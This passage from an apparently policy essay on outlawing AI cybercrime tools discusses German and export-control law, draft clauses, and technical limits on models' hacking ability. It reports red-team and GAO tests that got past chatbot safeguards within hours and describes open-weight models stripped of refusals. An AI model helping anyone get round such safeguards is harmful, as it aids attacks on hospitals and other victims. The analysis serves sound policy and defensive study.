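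In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court declined to hear complaints from three people because, on its reading of section 202c, none of them was at risk. One managed a company that tested customers' security by trying to break in, sometimes with malicious programs from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a Berlin professor who gave students tools such as Nmap and had heard that a few misused them. The third only had Nmap on a home computer.

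The court distinguished a program's purpose from its capabilities. The law covers a program only if someone developed or modified it intending to commit computer offences, and there must be outward evidence of that intention. The evidence may be in the program's design, or in sales methods and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, is not enough. The law therefore did not cover the professor or the Nmap user, regardless of what a few students did.

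The company's malicious programs probably had a criminal purpose, given where they came from. But its staff were not preparing an offence, because the owners of the computers had agreed to the tests. A prosecutor would have to show at least that the accused expected a crime and accepted it. This is a lower standard than the direct intent that EU law requires, though the court added that a prosecutor needs concrete evidence of acceptance.

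The court also said that stretching "purpose" to mean "suitability" would breach the German constitution's requirement that a criminal law make clear what it forbids. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, had argued that a program has no purpose of its own and that everything depends on the context in which someone uses it. The court's sensible answer was to look for what the developer wanted and to insist on evidence that other people can see.

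Judging a tool by its developer's purpose works less well when the developer and the seller are different people. If a criminal advertises an unmodified copy of Nmap as a tool for breaking into computers, the people who wrote Nmap still had a lawful purpose. Many AI crime tools could raise the same problem, because the seller may add only a name and some hidden instructions to a model that someone else trained. A court might treat the instructions as a modification, but the ruling doesn't settle this.

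Germans are still arguing about section 202c. Petersen and colleagues want to amend or abolish it and to punish the criminal use of tools instead of the tools themselves. They argue that criminals get the tools anyway, so the ban mainly deters honest researchers. Their main example is a programmer who was convicted after he found a serious security flaw in software from the company Modern Solution. They attribute the conviction to section 202c, but heise's *CCC* attributes it to section 202a, which prohibits unauthorised access. The news site is probably right, because the court had to decide whether a password that anyone could read in the software counted as special protection, which is an element of section 202a. The case is therefore poor evidence that a ban on tools endangers researchers, though it is good evidence that German law does.

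In 2024 Germany's justice ministry drafted a bill to separate security research from crime (BMJ, 2024). The bill would have left section 202c unchanged, since researchers whose access became lawful would no longer be preparing an offence. The Chaos Computer Club thought this was not enough. According to Rudl's *Raus aus der Grauzone* (2026), the bill never got beyond the ministry's draft, and the present government has so far made only a promise. heise's *Hacker Paragraph* reports that the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency has also called for protecting researchers from prosecution.

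Other countries have been quicker. Petersen and colleagues point to Poland, which exempts people who act only to make systems secure, and to Belgium and Portugal, which require researchers to report flaws promptly and meet other conditions. An exception limited to authorised testing would not help many of these researchers, because they often cannot get permission. In attempts cited by Petersen and colleagues, more than half of the people responsible for products never replied, and only about 13% of those asked allowed testing without conditions.

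### Export controls on "intrusion software"

Governments have also tried to define hacking tools by how they work. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which then had 41 member countries, coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. After the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with Western software, Britain and France persuaded the group in 2013 to control "intrusion software". Exporters would need a licence, but the sales themselves would not be illegal.

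The Wassenaar export controls defined intrusion software as a program "specially designed or modified" to hide from monitoring tools or get past a computer's defences (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). The software also had to extract data or change a program's normal operation to make it carry out outside instructions. The controls applied to the systems for operating intrusion software, such as the spying kits that companies sell to police, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself.

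Much ordinary security work fits this description. Symantec and FireEye, which sold security software, objected that their products alter how other programs run. The digital rights group EFF (2015) and others warned in joint comments that the controls would affect important research and testing tools. Just Security doubted that governments could write rules that cover FinFisher, a commercial spying program, without also covering automatic updaters and information about security flaws.

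The 2015 US proposal to implement the controls was even broader. A researcher might have needed a licence to share an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) with a foreign colleague in the same building. Requiring researchers to ask the government before communicating raises a free-speech problem as well as a practical one. Commenters feared that the rule would discourage lawful research around the world, according to Learn Export Compliance, and the government withdrew it.

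The other members had already adopted the controls, one of the American negotiators recalls in The Hill, so the United States had to persuade them to change the text. It failed in 2016 and succeeded in December 2017. The new version covered software specially designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything designed to communicate with it. It exempted updates the owner has authorised and technology exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks. Hinck notes that the broad definition of intrusion software remained, and that lawful tools outside these exemptions might still need a licence. US rules based on the revised text took effect only in 2022.

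The controls began with a specific and reasonable target, spying kits for repressive governments. But the drafters defined the kits by their technical features, not their purpose, and then took four years to exempt some of the people whose tools shared those features. An AI law that defined a crime tool as software that "finds and exploits flaws while avoiding detection" would have the same fault, because the definition would also cover any good security-testing agent.

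### A list of banned items or a test of purpose

A legislator could list the banned tools by name instead of defining them. A list is clear, and sellers can check it, but they can also rename a chatbot or change its instructions in an afternoon, while adding a name to an official list usually takes weeks or months.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a better solution. It defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, unless it is intended for permitted purposes and the "types and quantities" are consistent with those purposes. Chlorine is on none of the convention's lists, because industry and waterworks need it, but chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon. A new nerve agent is banned from the day someone makes it as a weapon, even if no official has heard of it. The lists determine what countries must declare and what inspectors check.

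A law on crime tools could likewise define the offence by purpose and include a list of known tools to help companies decide what to stop hosting. The rule about quantities is harder to adapt. A laboratory with several tonnes of nerve agent cannot claim to be doing research, but one copy of a program is as useful as a thousand. The closest equivalent to an excessive quantity is a feature that doesn't fit the claimed purpose, such as a module in a testing product that negotiates ransoms with victims.

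### Four ways to define a crime tool

Legislators can define a crime tool in four ways, or combine several of them. The laws above rely mostly on intent and on design or marketing. None of them uses a capability threshold, which would ban any AI system that scores above a set level on a hacking test.

| Definition | What the authorities must show | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The accused wanted someone to commit a crime with the tool | Misses a seller who is careful never to discuss customers' plans |
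| Design or marketing | The features, instructions or adverts point to crime | Misses a tool that its maker publishes without comment |
| Capability threshold | The tool scores above a fixed level in a hacking test | Covers defenders' best tools and misses weak crime tools |
| Effect | People have committed crimes with the tool | Covers popular lawful tools and misses new crime tools |

A capability threshold is the least vague definition, because a company can run the test before it sells anything, but it would often misidentify crime tools. A criminal chatbot may be built on an old open-weight model and be worse at hacking than an ordinary assistant. Its customers pay for it because it never refuses. If the threshold were low enough to cover that chatbot, it would cover every frontier model as well. As models improved, the government would have to keep raising the threshold, and more crime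 tools would fall below it. A threshold may still be useful for deciding which models need testing or safeguards.

Defining a cybercriminal tool by its effects has some appeal because victims care about the harm, not what the developer wanted. The EU's ban on manipulative AI partly takes this approach. For hacking tools, though, the result depends on whether the government looks at the number of criminal users or their share of all users. Suppose an ordinary assistant has 10 million users, 0.01% of whom commit crimes with it, and a chatbot sold on a criminal forum has 300 customers, 80% of whom do. The assistant then has 1,000 criminal users and the chatbot has 240, so the assistant is the worse tool by number. Using the share would correctly identify the chatbot as worse, but no court will get accurate figures on a criminal forum's customers.

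Intent and design are better guides to whether a tool is criminal, and the Budapest Convention requires both. This protects lawful developers well, but a seller can escape liability by hiding their intent or by selling a tool that someone else designed for lawful use.

### A model clause and five cases

A legislator might start by combining the Budapest wording with the British rule about belief:

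> **Draft clause**
>
> 1. Nobody may make, adapt, supply or offer an AI tool whose main purpose is to commit computer offences.
> 2. Nobody may supply an AI tool if they believe someone is likely to use it to commit a computer offence.
> 3. An AI tool is an AI system, access to one, or a program, instructions or data for use with one. A computer offence is doing any of the following without permission: breaking into a computer, intercepting or damaging data, or disrupting a system.
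> 4. This clause does not apply to the authorised testing or protection of computers.

The definition of an AI tool includes access so that it covers subscriptions. It includes instructions and data because they may be all the seller has added.

Paragraph 1 of the draft covers a seller on a crime forum who advertises a chatbot for malicious code and break-ins. It does not cover a seller whose chatbot only writes fake invoices and letters from imaginary relatives, because those customers commit fraud without breaking into anything. The tool offences in the Budapest and UN conventions have the same gap. Britain has a separate law for this, the Fraud Act 2006, which prohibits making and supplying articles for fraud.

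**The AI agent for authorised testing.** A company sells hospitals an agent that tries to break into their networks and reports what it finds. Breaking in with permission is not an offence, so paragraph 1 doesn't apply. Paragraph 2 probably does, because the company knows that criminals sometimes get hold of testing products. Paragraph 4 protects the hospital during the test, but selling the agent isn't testing, so the draft probably covers the company when it shouldn't.

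The developer of a frontier model with safeguards has trained it to refuse criminal requests and closes suspicious accounts. But with hundreds of millions of users, the developer knows that somebody will get past the safeguards. Paragraph 2 therefore makes every sale a possible offence, and the safeguards are no defence. It also gives developers a reason not to look for misuse, because a developer that never looks can deny believing that its model would be misused, while one that publishes its findings has provided evidence of that belief.

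**The open-weight model without its safeguards.** Someone alters a published model so that it no longer refuses anything, and posts the result online. A gang could use it, but so could a novelist or a security researcher who is tired of refusals. Paragraph 2 of the draft covers the person who posts it, whatever their reason, so it applies to many people it shouldn't as well as those it should. For example, it would cover a university group that shared an altered model with other researchers to study how safeguards fail, if the group expected a copy to leak.

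A researcher finds a flaw in hospital software and tells the manufacturer, which repairs it. The researcher then publishes a working exploit that testing agents can run, so that hospitals can check whether the repair has worked. The researcher knows that criminals will try the exploit on hospitals that have not installed the repair, so paragraph 2 applies. Paragraph 4 gives no clear protection because nobody authorised the publication.

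The free-speech objection is also strongest for exploits, because an exploit is a tool that also shows other experts exactly what was wrong. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the constitution's protection of free speech covers source code. Another, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A legislature can therefore restrict harmful code in some cases, but punishing a researcher for a publication because strangers might misuse it would be much harder to defend.

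Most of the mistakes come from paragraph 2. The amended clause replaces belief about the public at large with knowledge about a particular customer. It also adds fraud, tells the court what counts as evidence of purpose, and protects research:

> **Amended clause**
>
> 1. Nobody may make, adapt, supply or offer an AI tool if committing computer offences or fraud is one of its main purposes.
> 2. The court must decide what a reasonable person would conclude about the tool's purpose from its design, instructions and advertising, and from the supplier's dealings with customers. The tool's abilities, or its misuse by some customers, are not enough to establish that purpose. The prosecutor must prove that the accused knew the facts supporting that conclusion.
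> 3. Nobody may supply any other AI tool to someone they know intends to commit such an offence with it.
> 4. Paragraph 1 does not apply to someone acting in good faith to test, protect or study the security of computers.

The definitions stay the same. The phrase "one of its main purposes" closes the same loophole as the wording of the blinding laser ban.

The amended clause covers both forum chatbots, including the one for fake invoices. It also covers a seller who rents out an unmodified model, because the seller's adverts and replies to customers are evidence of what is on offer. A seller who advises customers on how much ransom to demand is still covered even if a note says the chatbot is "for educational use only".

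The company with the testing agent now commits no offence unless it knows that a particular buyer is planning an attack. The frontier developer commits one only if it learns that an account belongs to the hospital gang and keeps serving it. The developer no longer has a reason to avoid looking for misuse in general. Requiring it to have safeguards would need a separate rule.

The researcher is protected both because the exploit's main purpose is to check a repair and because the researcher is studying security in good faith. Publishing before the manufacturer has had time to repair the flaw would be a harder case. A legislature that wants more certainty could require prompt reporting, as Belgium and Portugal do.

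The clause covers only some altered open-weight models. It applies to someone who trains a model on fake login pages and malicious code and offers it on a crime forum. Someone who only removes the model's refusals and posts it on an ordinary website without comment is not covered, although a gang would get almost the same tool.

| Case | Should a ban cover it? | Draft clause | Amended clause |
|---|---|---|---|
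| Chatbot sold on crime forums | Yes | Only if it is for computer offences, not fraud alone | Yes |
| AI agent for authorised testing | No | Probably | No |
| Frontier model with safeguards | No | Yes | No, unless the developer knowingly serves a criminal |
| Open-weight model without its safeguards | If its maker or supplier offers it for crime | Nearly always | Only if there is evidence of a criminal purpose |
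| Researcher's published exploit | No | Yes | No |

A legislature could close the remaining gap by prohibiting anyone from removing a model's safeguards. But that would make altering software an offence whatever the reason, and it would stop security researchers from removing refusals that get in the way of lawful work. It seems better to accept the gap in this clause, since anyone who sells the altered model to criminals or knowingly supplies it to a gang still commits the offence.

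The amended clause is vaguer than a list or a test score, because a company cannot be sure what a reasonable person would conclude about its product. US courts have faced the same objection to laws on pipes and other drug equipment, which also have innocent uses. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a town's licensing rule for items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The shop had displayed some of its goods near drug magazines, which made it hard to argue that it had been confused about the rule. In *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994), the court upheld a criminal ban on drug equipment and required proof that the seller knew customers were likely to use the goods with drugs. Paragraph 2 of the amended clause includes a similar knowledge requirement, which makes the law fairer to people who could not have known they were breaking it.

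These cases suggest that a US court would probably not reject the amended clause as too vague, though software is harder to judge than a pipe. Adverts for testing agents will be the hardest to interpret, because a promise that the agent can avoid detection may appeal both to a gang and to a hospital that needs to know whether its staff would notice a quiet intruder. The court would have to consider other evidence, such as whether the company checks who its customers are and whether the agent asks for proof of permission before it attacks.

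## Applying the ban to general-purpose models

The amended clause barely affects the companies that make frontier models, since a developer breaks it only by knowingly serving a criminal. Yet the hospital gang may get more help from an ordinary assistant than from a chatbot it bought on a forum. A legislature might therefore also want to require developers to build models that are good at programming but poor at cyberattacks.

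Developers can try to apply the ban to a general-purpose model in four ways: filter the training data, remove knowledge from the finished model, train the model to refuse and monitor its users, or reserve the strongest abilities for verified defenders. Filtering and removal reduce the model's ability to attack, while refusals and restricted access leave that ability in place and limit who can use it. Filtering has worked well in biology, but there is no good evidence yet that filtering or removal can produce a frontier model that is good at programming without also being good at hacking. Companies mostly rely on refusals and restricted access.

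### Filtering the training data

A language model learns by predicting text, so it learns little about a subject that is missing from its training data. A developer can therefore train a small model, called a classifier, to recognise text about an unwanted subject and remove it from the training data. The developer then trains the main model on the remaining text and tests it on both the removed subject and everything else.

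In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text about dual-use biology from models' training data. The resulting models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, but their general abilities did not suffer. To simulate an attack, the researchers then retrained the models on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), about as much text as 2,000 long novels.

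A classifier that removes whole documents from training data discards a lot of harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in the documents it keeps. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an experiment that removed individual tokens instead, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model that was equally bad at medicine. For their largest models, this was less than 1/7,000 of the computing power used to train the filtered model with token filtering, and about 1/30 with document filtering. The models lost a little ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and none in other sciences. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer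 than frontier models have.

Deciding what to filter from training data is harder for hacking than for biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares two filters for biology: a weak one that removed only biology articles, and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A stricter filter removes more dangerous knowledge but also more useful knowledge. A strict filter for hacking would extend to programming, removing bug reports, security updates and explanations of how programs misuse memory, which also teach a model to write safe code. A model trained without texts about a common flaw will probably write programs that contain it.

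Filtering training data also has no effect on what a model reads later. An agent with internet access can look up the missing material, and a gang can paste it into the prompt.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Retraining a large model on different data is very expensive, so researchers have also looked for ways to remove knowledge from a finished model, which they call unlearning. The developer collects examples of what to remove and what to keep, then trains the model further to make it worse on the first set without making it worse on the second. The developer then tests whether the knowledge is really gone and whether the model has lost anything else.

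*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports the experiment closest to what a legislator would want. It trained a model to do badly on questions about offensive cybersecurity while still doing well on questions about general computing. The model's performance on the offensive questions fell greatly, with minimal effect on the computing questions or on a broad test of knowledge. But answering questions about attacks is different from carrying one out, and a model that fails the questions may still be good enough at programming to spot a flaw in code it is shown.

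Researchers can also remove a whole skill from a model. In *Reveal and Release* (2025), they reduced a model's score on one set of programming problems to zero, and the model could still solve school mathematics problems, even though earlier work had found that coding and mathematics activate overlapping neurons. A law on crime tools would require more precision, because developers would have to remove one kind of programming and leave the rest.

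Developers can suppress particular pieces of code more precisely than they can suppress a skill. The method in *UNBIND* (2026) steers a model's internal activity while it runs, so that it stops reproducing chosen pieces of code. The similarity between the model's output and that code fell by 97% to 99%, while its success rate on two sets of ordinary programming problems fell by less than two percentage points. Several of the 14 other methods compared suppressed the code only by making the model much worse at programming. A developer who tried to suppress hacking would risk the same result. Steering also works only if whoever runs the model applies it, so it would not restrain someone who had downloaded the weights.

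Unlearning is difficult because a model's knowledge of a subject is "distributed and entangled across parameters" (Shankar 2026, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*). Some researchers are therefore trying to collect the dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that they can remove. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* reserves some parameters for the dangerous subject. During training, text on that subject changes only those parameters, and the developer then sets them to zero. When some of the training text was mislabeled, this method removed knowledge of biology more thoroughly than filtering did.

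*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a version for models made of many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which experts handle each token. The developer designates a few experts for hazardous knowledge, then trains the model further so that hazardous text changes only those experts and the router. For ordinary text, the developer switches the designated experts off, so the others learn to work without them and gradually lose the hazardous knowledge they already held.

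A developer could delete the experts designated to hold hacking knowledge from the public model and keep them in a version for hospital security staff. This would let legislators restrict public access without blocking defensive use, but it can work only if hacking knowledge is separable from other knowledge. If hacking is mostly good programming used for a bad purpose, there is little to put in those experts.

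### Why biology may be easier

A ban is easier to apply to biology than to hacking for two reasons. First, few customers need to know how to make a virus more dangerous, and a classifier can recognise much of the text about it. Customers who write software, by contrast, need help every day with finding mistakes in code. Second, knowledge missing from a model is harder to replace in biology, because testing a virus requires a laboratory. A model that knows little about hacking but programs well can try an attack on a test computer, see it fail and try again within seconds.

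Even in biology, filtering a model's training data is not a permanent safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA instead of ordinary text, left out the genomes of some viruses. Other researchers have since retrained it on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Nobody knows how strong those abilities would have been without the filtering, so it may still have limited them.

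### Hacking ability in models that nobody trained to hack

Company reports are the best evidence on frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that the company had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking ability. The Decoder describes a big improvement in its coding. The model was worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then keeping from the public, but it was also less capable in general, so the comparison does not show how much the experiments reduced its hacking ability.

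Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which it had not deliberately trained on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes any hacking skill to general improvement. The company turned off the safeguards and compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, its strongest hacking model at the time:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
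|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for the Firefox browser, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits for the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Simulated attacks in several stages that the model completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The first two columns suggest that a rule about capabilities would work poorly. Opus 5 was not deliberately trained in hacking, yet it produced six times as many Firefox exploits as its predecessor. This fits the benchmark evidence that AI abilities tend to rise together.

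The last two columns give a little more reason for hope. Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but was worse at exploiting them, although it matched or beat Mythos 5 on many tests of general ability. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic describes the gap in exploitation as deliberate. Perhaps developers can limit a model's ability to exploit flaws, which is more harmful than the ability to find them, by not training it to hack. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without hacking tasks, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may differ in other ways too.

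The gap may also matter less in practice than it appears to in the table. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks. The model took over a company network in 8 of 10 attempts, about as often as Mythos 5. The institute judged that Opus 5 could attack a small business with weak security once it was inside the network. The simulation had no human defenders, which makes the result less alarming, but a small hospital may not have anyone watching its network at night either.

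By October, Anthropic was describing a newer general-purpose model, Opus 5.5, as its most capable yet for cybersecurity.

A model's general abilities can also threaten security without anything that looks like hacking. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. These weaknesses are mathematical, so they are as old as the methods themselves. They do not affect the newest US standards, which use different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before announcing them and are withholding their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

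The companies did not reveal how they trained these models, so they may have trained them specifically in codebreaking. General research ability seems a likelier explanation, because the weaknesses are mathematical and new models such as Opus 5 have also improved at mathematics. A developer could remove every text about breaking into computers from the training data and still have a model that finds a flaw in a cipher, and preventing that would require a model that is bad at mathematics.

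Banning the codebreaking ability would also have hurt defenders. The companies test for it before release partly to give defenders time to act, and here the testing gave them a warning. After the discovery, the companies promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they did not promise to remove the ability.

A legislature that wanted to limit hacking ability anyway would need a test of compliance. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI. This matters because Opus 5, for example, would look nearly as dangerous as Mythos 5 on a test of finding flaws but considerably less dangerous on a test of exploiting them.

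### Refusals and monitoring

A developer that can't remove an ability from a model can still try to stop people from using it. The developer can train the model by rewarding it for refusing criminal requests, then add monitoring. In Opus 5, a simple detector called a probe checks the model's internal activity in every conversation. If the probe flags an exchange, a second AI model examines it, and the system decides whether to block it.

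In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names (Insurance Journal, 2026). The public version, Fable 5, passes requests about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. The other version, Mythos 5, lacks some of these safeguards, and only approved groups can use it. Fable 5 is probably the closest thing yet to a model that is good at programming but bad at cyberattacks, although its weights still contain the ability to carry them out.

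Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block. They should always block ransomware, other malicious software and data theft. They should also block exploit writing and penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) until Anthropic has better ways to limit these to people it trusts. The company accepts that such work is routine for security professionals. The classifiers should allow secure coding, repairing known flaws and investigating attacks. Anthropic would mostly like to allow work that falls in between, such as scanning public systems, but often blocks it as a "safety margin".

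The hospital's security staff can therefore use Fable 5 to repair a flaw, but not to check whether a gang could have exploited it. These classifiers don't cover fraud, so developers would need other safeguards to comply with a law that also covers fake invoices.

Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal", as CyberScoop reported. According to SecurityWeek, at least 95% of sessions never triggered the switch to the weaker model. Because criminals are rare, most of the sessions that do trigger it can still be lawful. Suppose 5% of sessions triggered the switch, one session in a thousand is criminal, and the classifiers catch every criminal. Then 98% of the switched sessions are lawful. Most of those users lose only some quality, because the weaker model answers instead.

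Anthropic has since relaxed the rules, and it expected the classifiers for Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those for Fable 5. Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which programmers do all the time. It is not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers are more likely to need this. The distinction is sensible, but it fails for open-source software, because attackers can read the source code as easily as defenders can.

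People who try hard enough can usually get past refusals. According to The Decoder, the Security Institute took six hours to develop a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in its test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming that the final version worked. An ordinary gang might take much longer than these expert testers, though it could also copy a published method.

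In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, using methods that were already common. They randomly assigned each chatbot one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people or a physical attack on the electricity grid. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, released on November 18, 2026, reports that all four produced a workable plan with specific targets and methods in less than 12 hours. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Safeguards reacted in every case, for example by refusing or suspending the account, but the investigators got around them.

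The tests did not involve hacking. Each chatbot was given only one scenario, so the results can't show which company's safeguards are best or how often an ordinary person would succeed. Companies have also since replaced many of the models. But GAO notes that none of the information was new, and that the chatbots helped by assembling it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. This applies to cybercrime too, because planning is a general ability that would remain intact if a developer filtered out secret or specialised material.

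A law that required unbreakable safeguards would therefore ban every public chatbot, while one that required only some safeguards would achieve little, since all four companies in the GAO tests had them. The EU's rule on nude images falls between the two, since it depends on whether the harmful output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and whether the provider corrects misuse. For hacking, a regulator could set a minimum amount of skilled work that safeguards must withstand and a deadline for fixing any weakness that testers report. Six hours of work is probably too low a minimum for a model that can take over a company network.

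Imperfect safeguards are still worth having because they slow the gang down, and each failed attempt gives the company a chance to notice the account. They also make the amended clause more useful, because once staff have reviewed an alert, the company may have the knowledge that the offence requires.

### Access for verified defenders

Refusals treat the hospital's testers and the gang alike, because both ask for the same thing. Restricted access is a way to tell them apart by checking who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in the version of October 2026, works as follows:

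1. An organisation applies once for all its staff. It proves its identity, describes its security work and confirms that it has certain protections for its accounts.
2. Anthropic aims to reply within seven working days and assigns the highest of three levels of access for which the organisation qualifies.
3. The classifiers then block less of the organisation's work. By default, Anthropic keeps records of what it does with the model, so that it can look for misuse.
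4. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the access at any time.

Individuals can apply only for the lowest level. For the highest, Anthropic reviews every organisation together with the US government.

Restricted access is the most promising of the four methods for dual-use abilities, because hospital staff keep a tool that the gang does not get. But it excludes many honest people. Anthropic may turn down applicants whose identity it can't confirm, or who work in a country whose government might force them to share their access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. A lone researcher who finds flaws in hospital software may not get enough access to prove the flaws are real.

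Restrictions on resale matter too, because many hospitals buy security from other companies. A security company approved for the service may have its own staff test a hospital's systems and give the hospital a report. But Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that customers operate, so the company in the previous chapter's example, which sells hospitals an agent for authorised testing, could not yet use this access to build it, even though selling the agent would be legal.

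If a government made verified access compulsory, it would in effect let AI companies decide who counts as a defender. It could reduce this problem by letting applicants appeal, or by having a public body certify defenders once for all developers. Either would cost money, and a public body might be slow. The government would also have to protect approved accounts, because a gang that cannot get verified may try to steal a verified user's login. Anthropic is requiring stronger login checks for its lowest level of verified access by December 15.

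Restricted access works only as long as nobody else offers the same ability without restrictions. While Anthropic was limiting Mythos to a small group, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release, and the Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in hacking tests. Unlike a voluntary scheme, a law could solve this by binding every developer in the country, but it couldn't do the same for models that people can download from abroad.

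### How long the restrictions last

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag averaged about three months. That estimate is a year old and measures general ability, so the lag in hacking may be longer or shorter.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January that can break into a typical hospital's computer systems, and gives it only to verified defenders. A criminal gang can download an equally capable model in April if publicly available models lag by three months, or in October if they lag by nine. Hospitals have until then to repair their systems, and a hospital that takes a year will be exposed in either case. A government that relies on developers to restrict access should therefore plan the repairs before the restriction starts.

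Once an equally capable model is freely available, the restriction does less good and still burdens lawful users. Anthropic already accounts for this by trying to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, while preferring to allow the search if they can, so that defenders can repair the flaws. A law could similarly require regulators to review each restriction whenever a comparable open-weight model appears. Regulators would have to check what people actually do with that model, since a model that is good at hacking may still be too expensive for most gangs to run.

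Lawmakers could instead try to make open-weight models safer. Training models to refuse harmful requests helps little, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals out. Filtering dangerous material from the training data is the best candidate, because *Deep Ignorance* found that its effect survived a good deal of retraining. But that experiment was about biology, and only one skilled person has to restore the missing ability and share the resulting model. A legislature could require publishers to test how much retraining it takes to make a model good at hacking. If it always took very little, publishers could comply only by keeping the most capable models private.

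In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect that without stronger government intervention, companies will probably publish highly capable models, drastically increasing the large-scale risks from malicious people. They worry mainly about biological weapons, which they think are much easier to make than to defend against. The outlook is better for software, because a patch can reach millions of computers in a day, though hospitals are often slow to install patches.

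For much ordinary cybercrime, the lag hardly matters because criminals don't need a frontier model. GAO's report on cybersecurity describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into devices on a large scale. The attacker relied on stolen login details, and the devices had weak passwords and no second login check, which would probably have stopped the attacker whichever model they used. Open-weight models that can help with such attacks are probably already on many people's computers, and imposing duties on developers would not remove them.

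## Enforcing the ban and measuring its effect

Police have been closing illegal online services for years, and the best evidence on what this achieves comes from booters. A booter sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer or website with so much traffic that nobody else can reach it. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. Like criminal chatbots, booters require no technical skill from the customer, and many claim a lawful purpose, in their case testing how much traffic a server can handle.

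### From a test purchase to a trial

The largest campaign against booters began in December 2022 and involved the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) and the Dutch police. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of them had helped to prepare it by checking every known booter weekly and ranking them by number of attacks. Investigators then made test purchases to confirm that the services carried out illegal attacks.

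A test purchase would be even more useful against someone selling a criminal chatbot. It would give the prosecutor the instructions and the seller's replies to a customer, which are the evidence of purpose the amended clause requires. It might also reveal which company's model the chatbot used.

The police next seized 49 of the booters' domains, or web addresses. American companies such as Cloudflare and Namecheap suspended the domains and redirected visitors to a police page. This took about half of the working booters offline. The seizures were easy because operators had registered 43 of the 49 domains in the US. When the police seized 13 more in May 2023, only nine were American. They had to leave one booter to foreign police because both its domain and its hosting were outside the US.

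Cutting off payment can hurt a seller without any arrest. PayPal closed the accounts of many booters, and at vDOS, one of the largest, only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. vDOS probably stayed profitable anyway, according to Collier, Thomas and colleagues in *Booting the Booters* (2019). A chatbot seller also depends on hosting and payment companies, and often on an AI company that can close the seller's account.

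Prosecution is much slower. In early 2015, someone leaked the customer database of LizardStresser, a booter that had been running for only a few weeks. Authorities arrested two alleged operators in October 2016, and one of them received a three-month sentence in March 2018. A chatbot seller could rename its product dozens of times in three years.

Most cases also need cooperation between countries. When police closed the booter Webstresser in April 2018, they arrested its alleged administrators in Britain, Croatia, Canada and Serbia. The Budapest Convention requires its members to preserve evidence for one another and, in many cases, to extradite suspects, but it is of little use against a seller in Russia, which has not joined.

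### How long the effect of a takedown lasts

Collier and colleagues measured the effect of police action with decoy computers that imitate the badly configured machines booters use to amplify their traffic. When a booter tries to use a decoy, the decoy records the victim's address. The researchers counted attacks each week from June 2016 to April 2019 and fitted a model of the form

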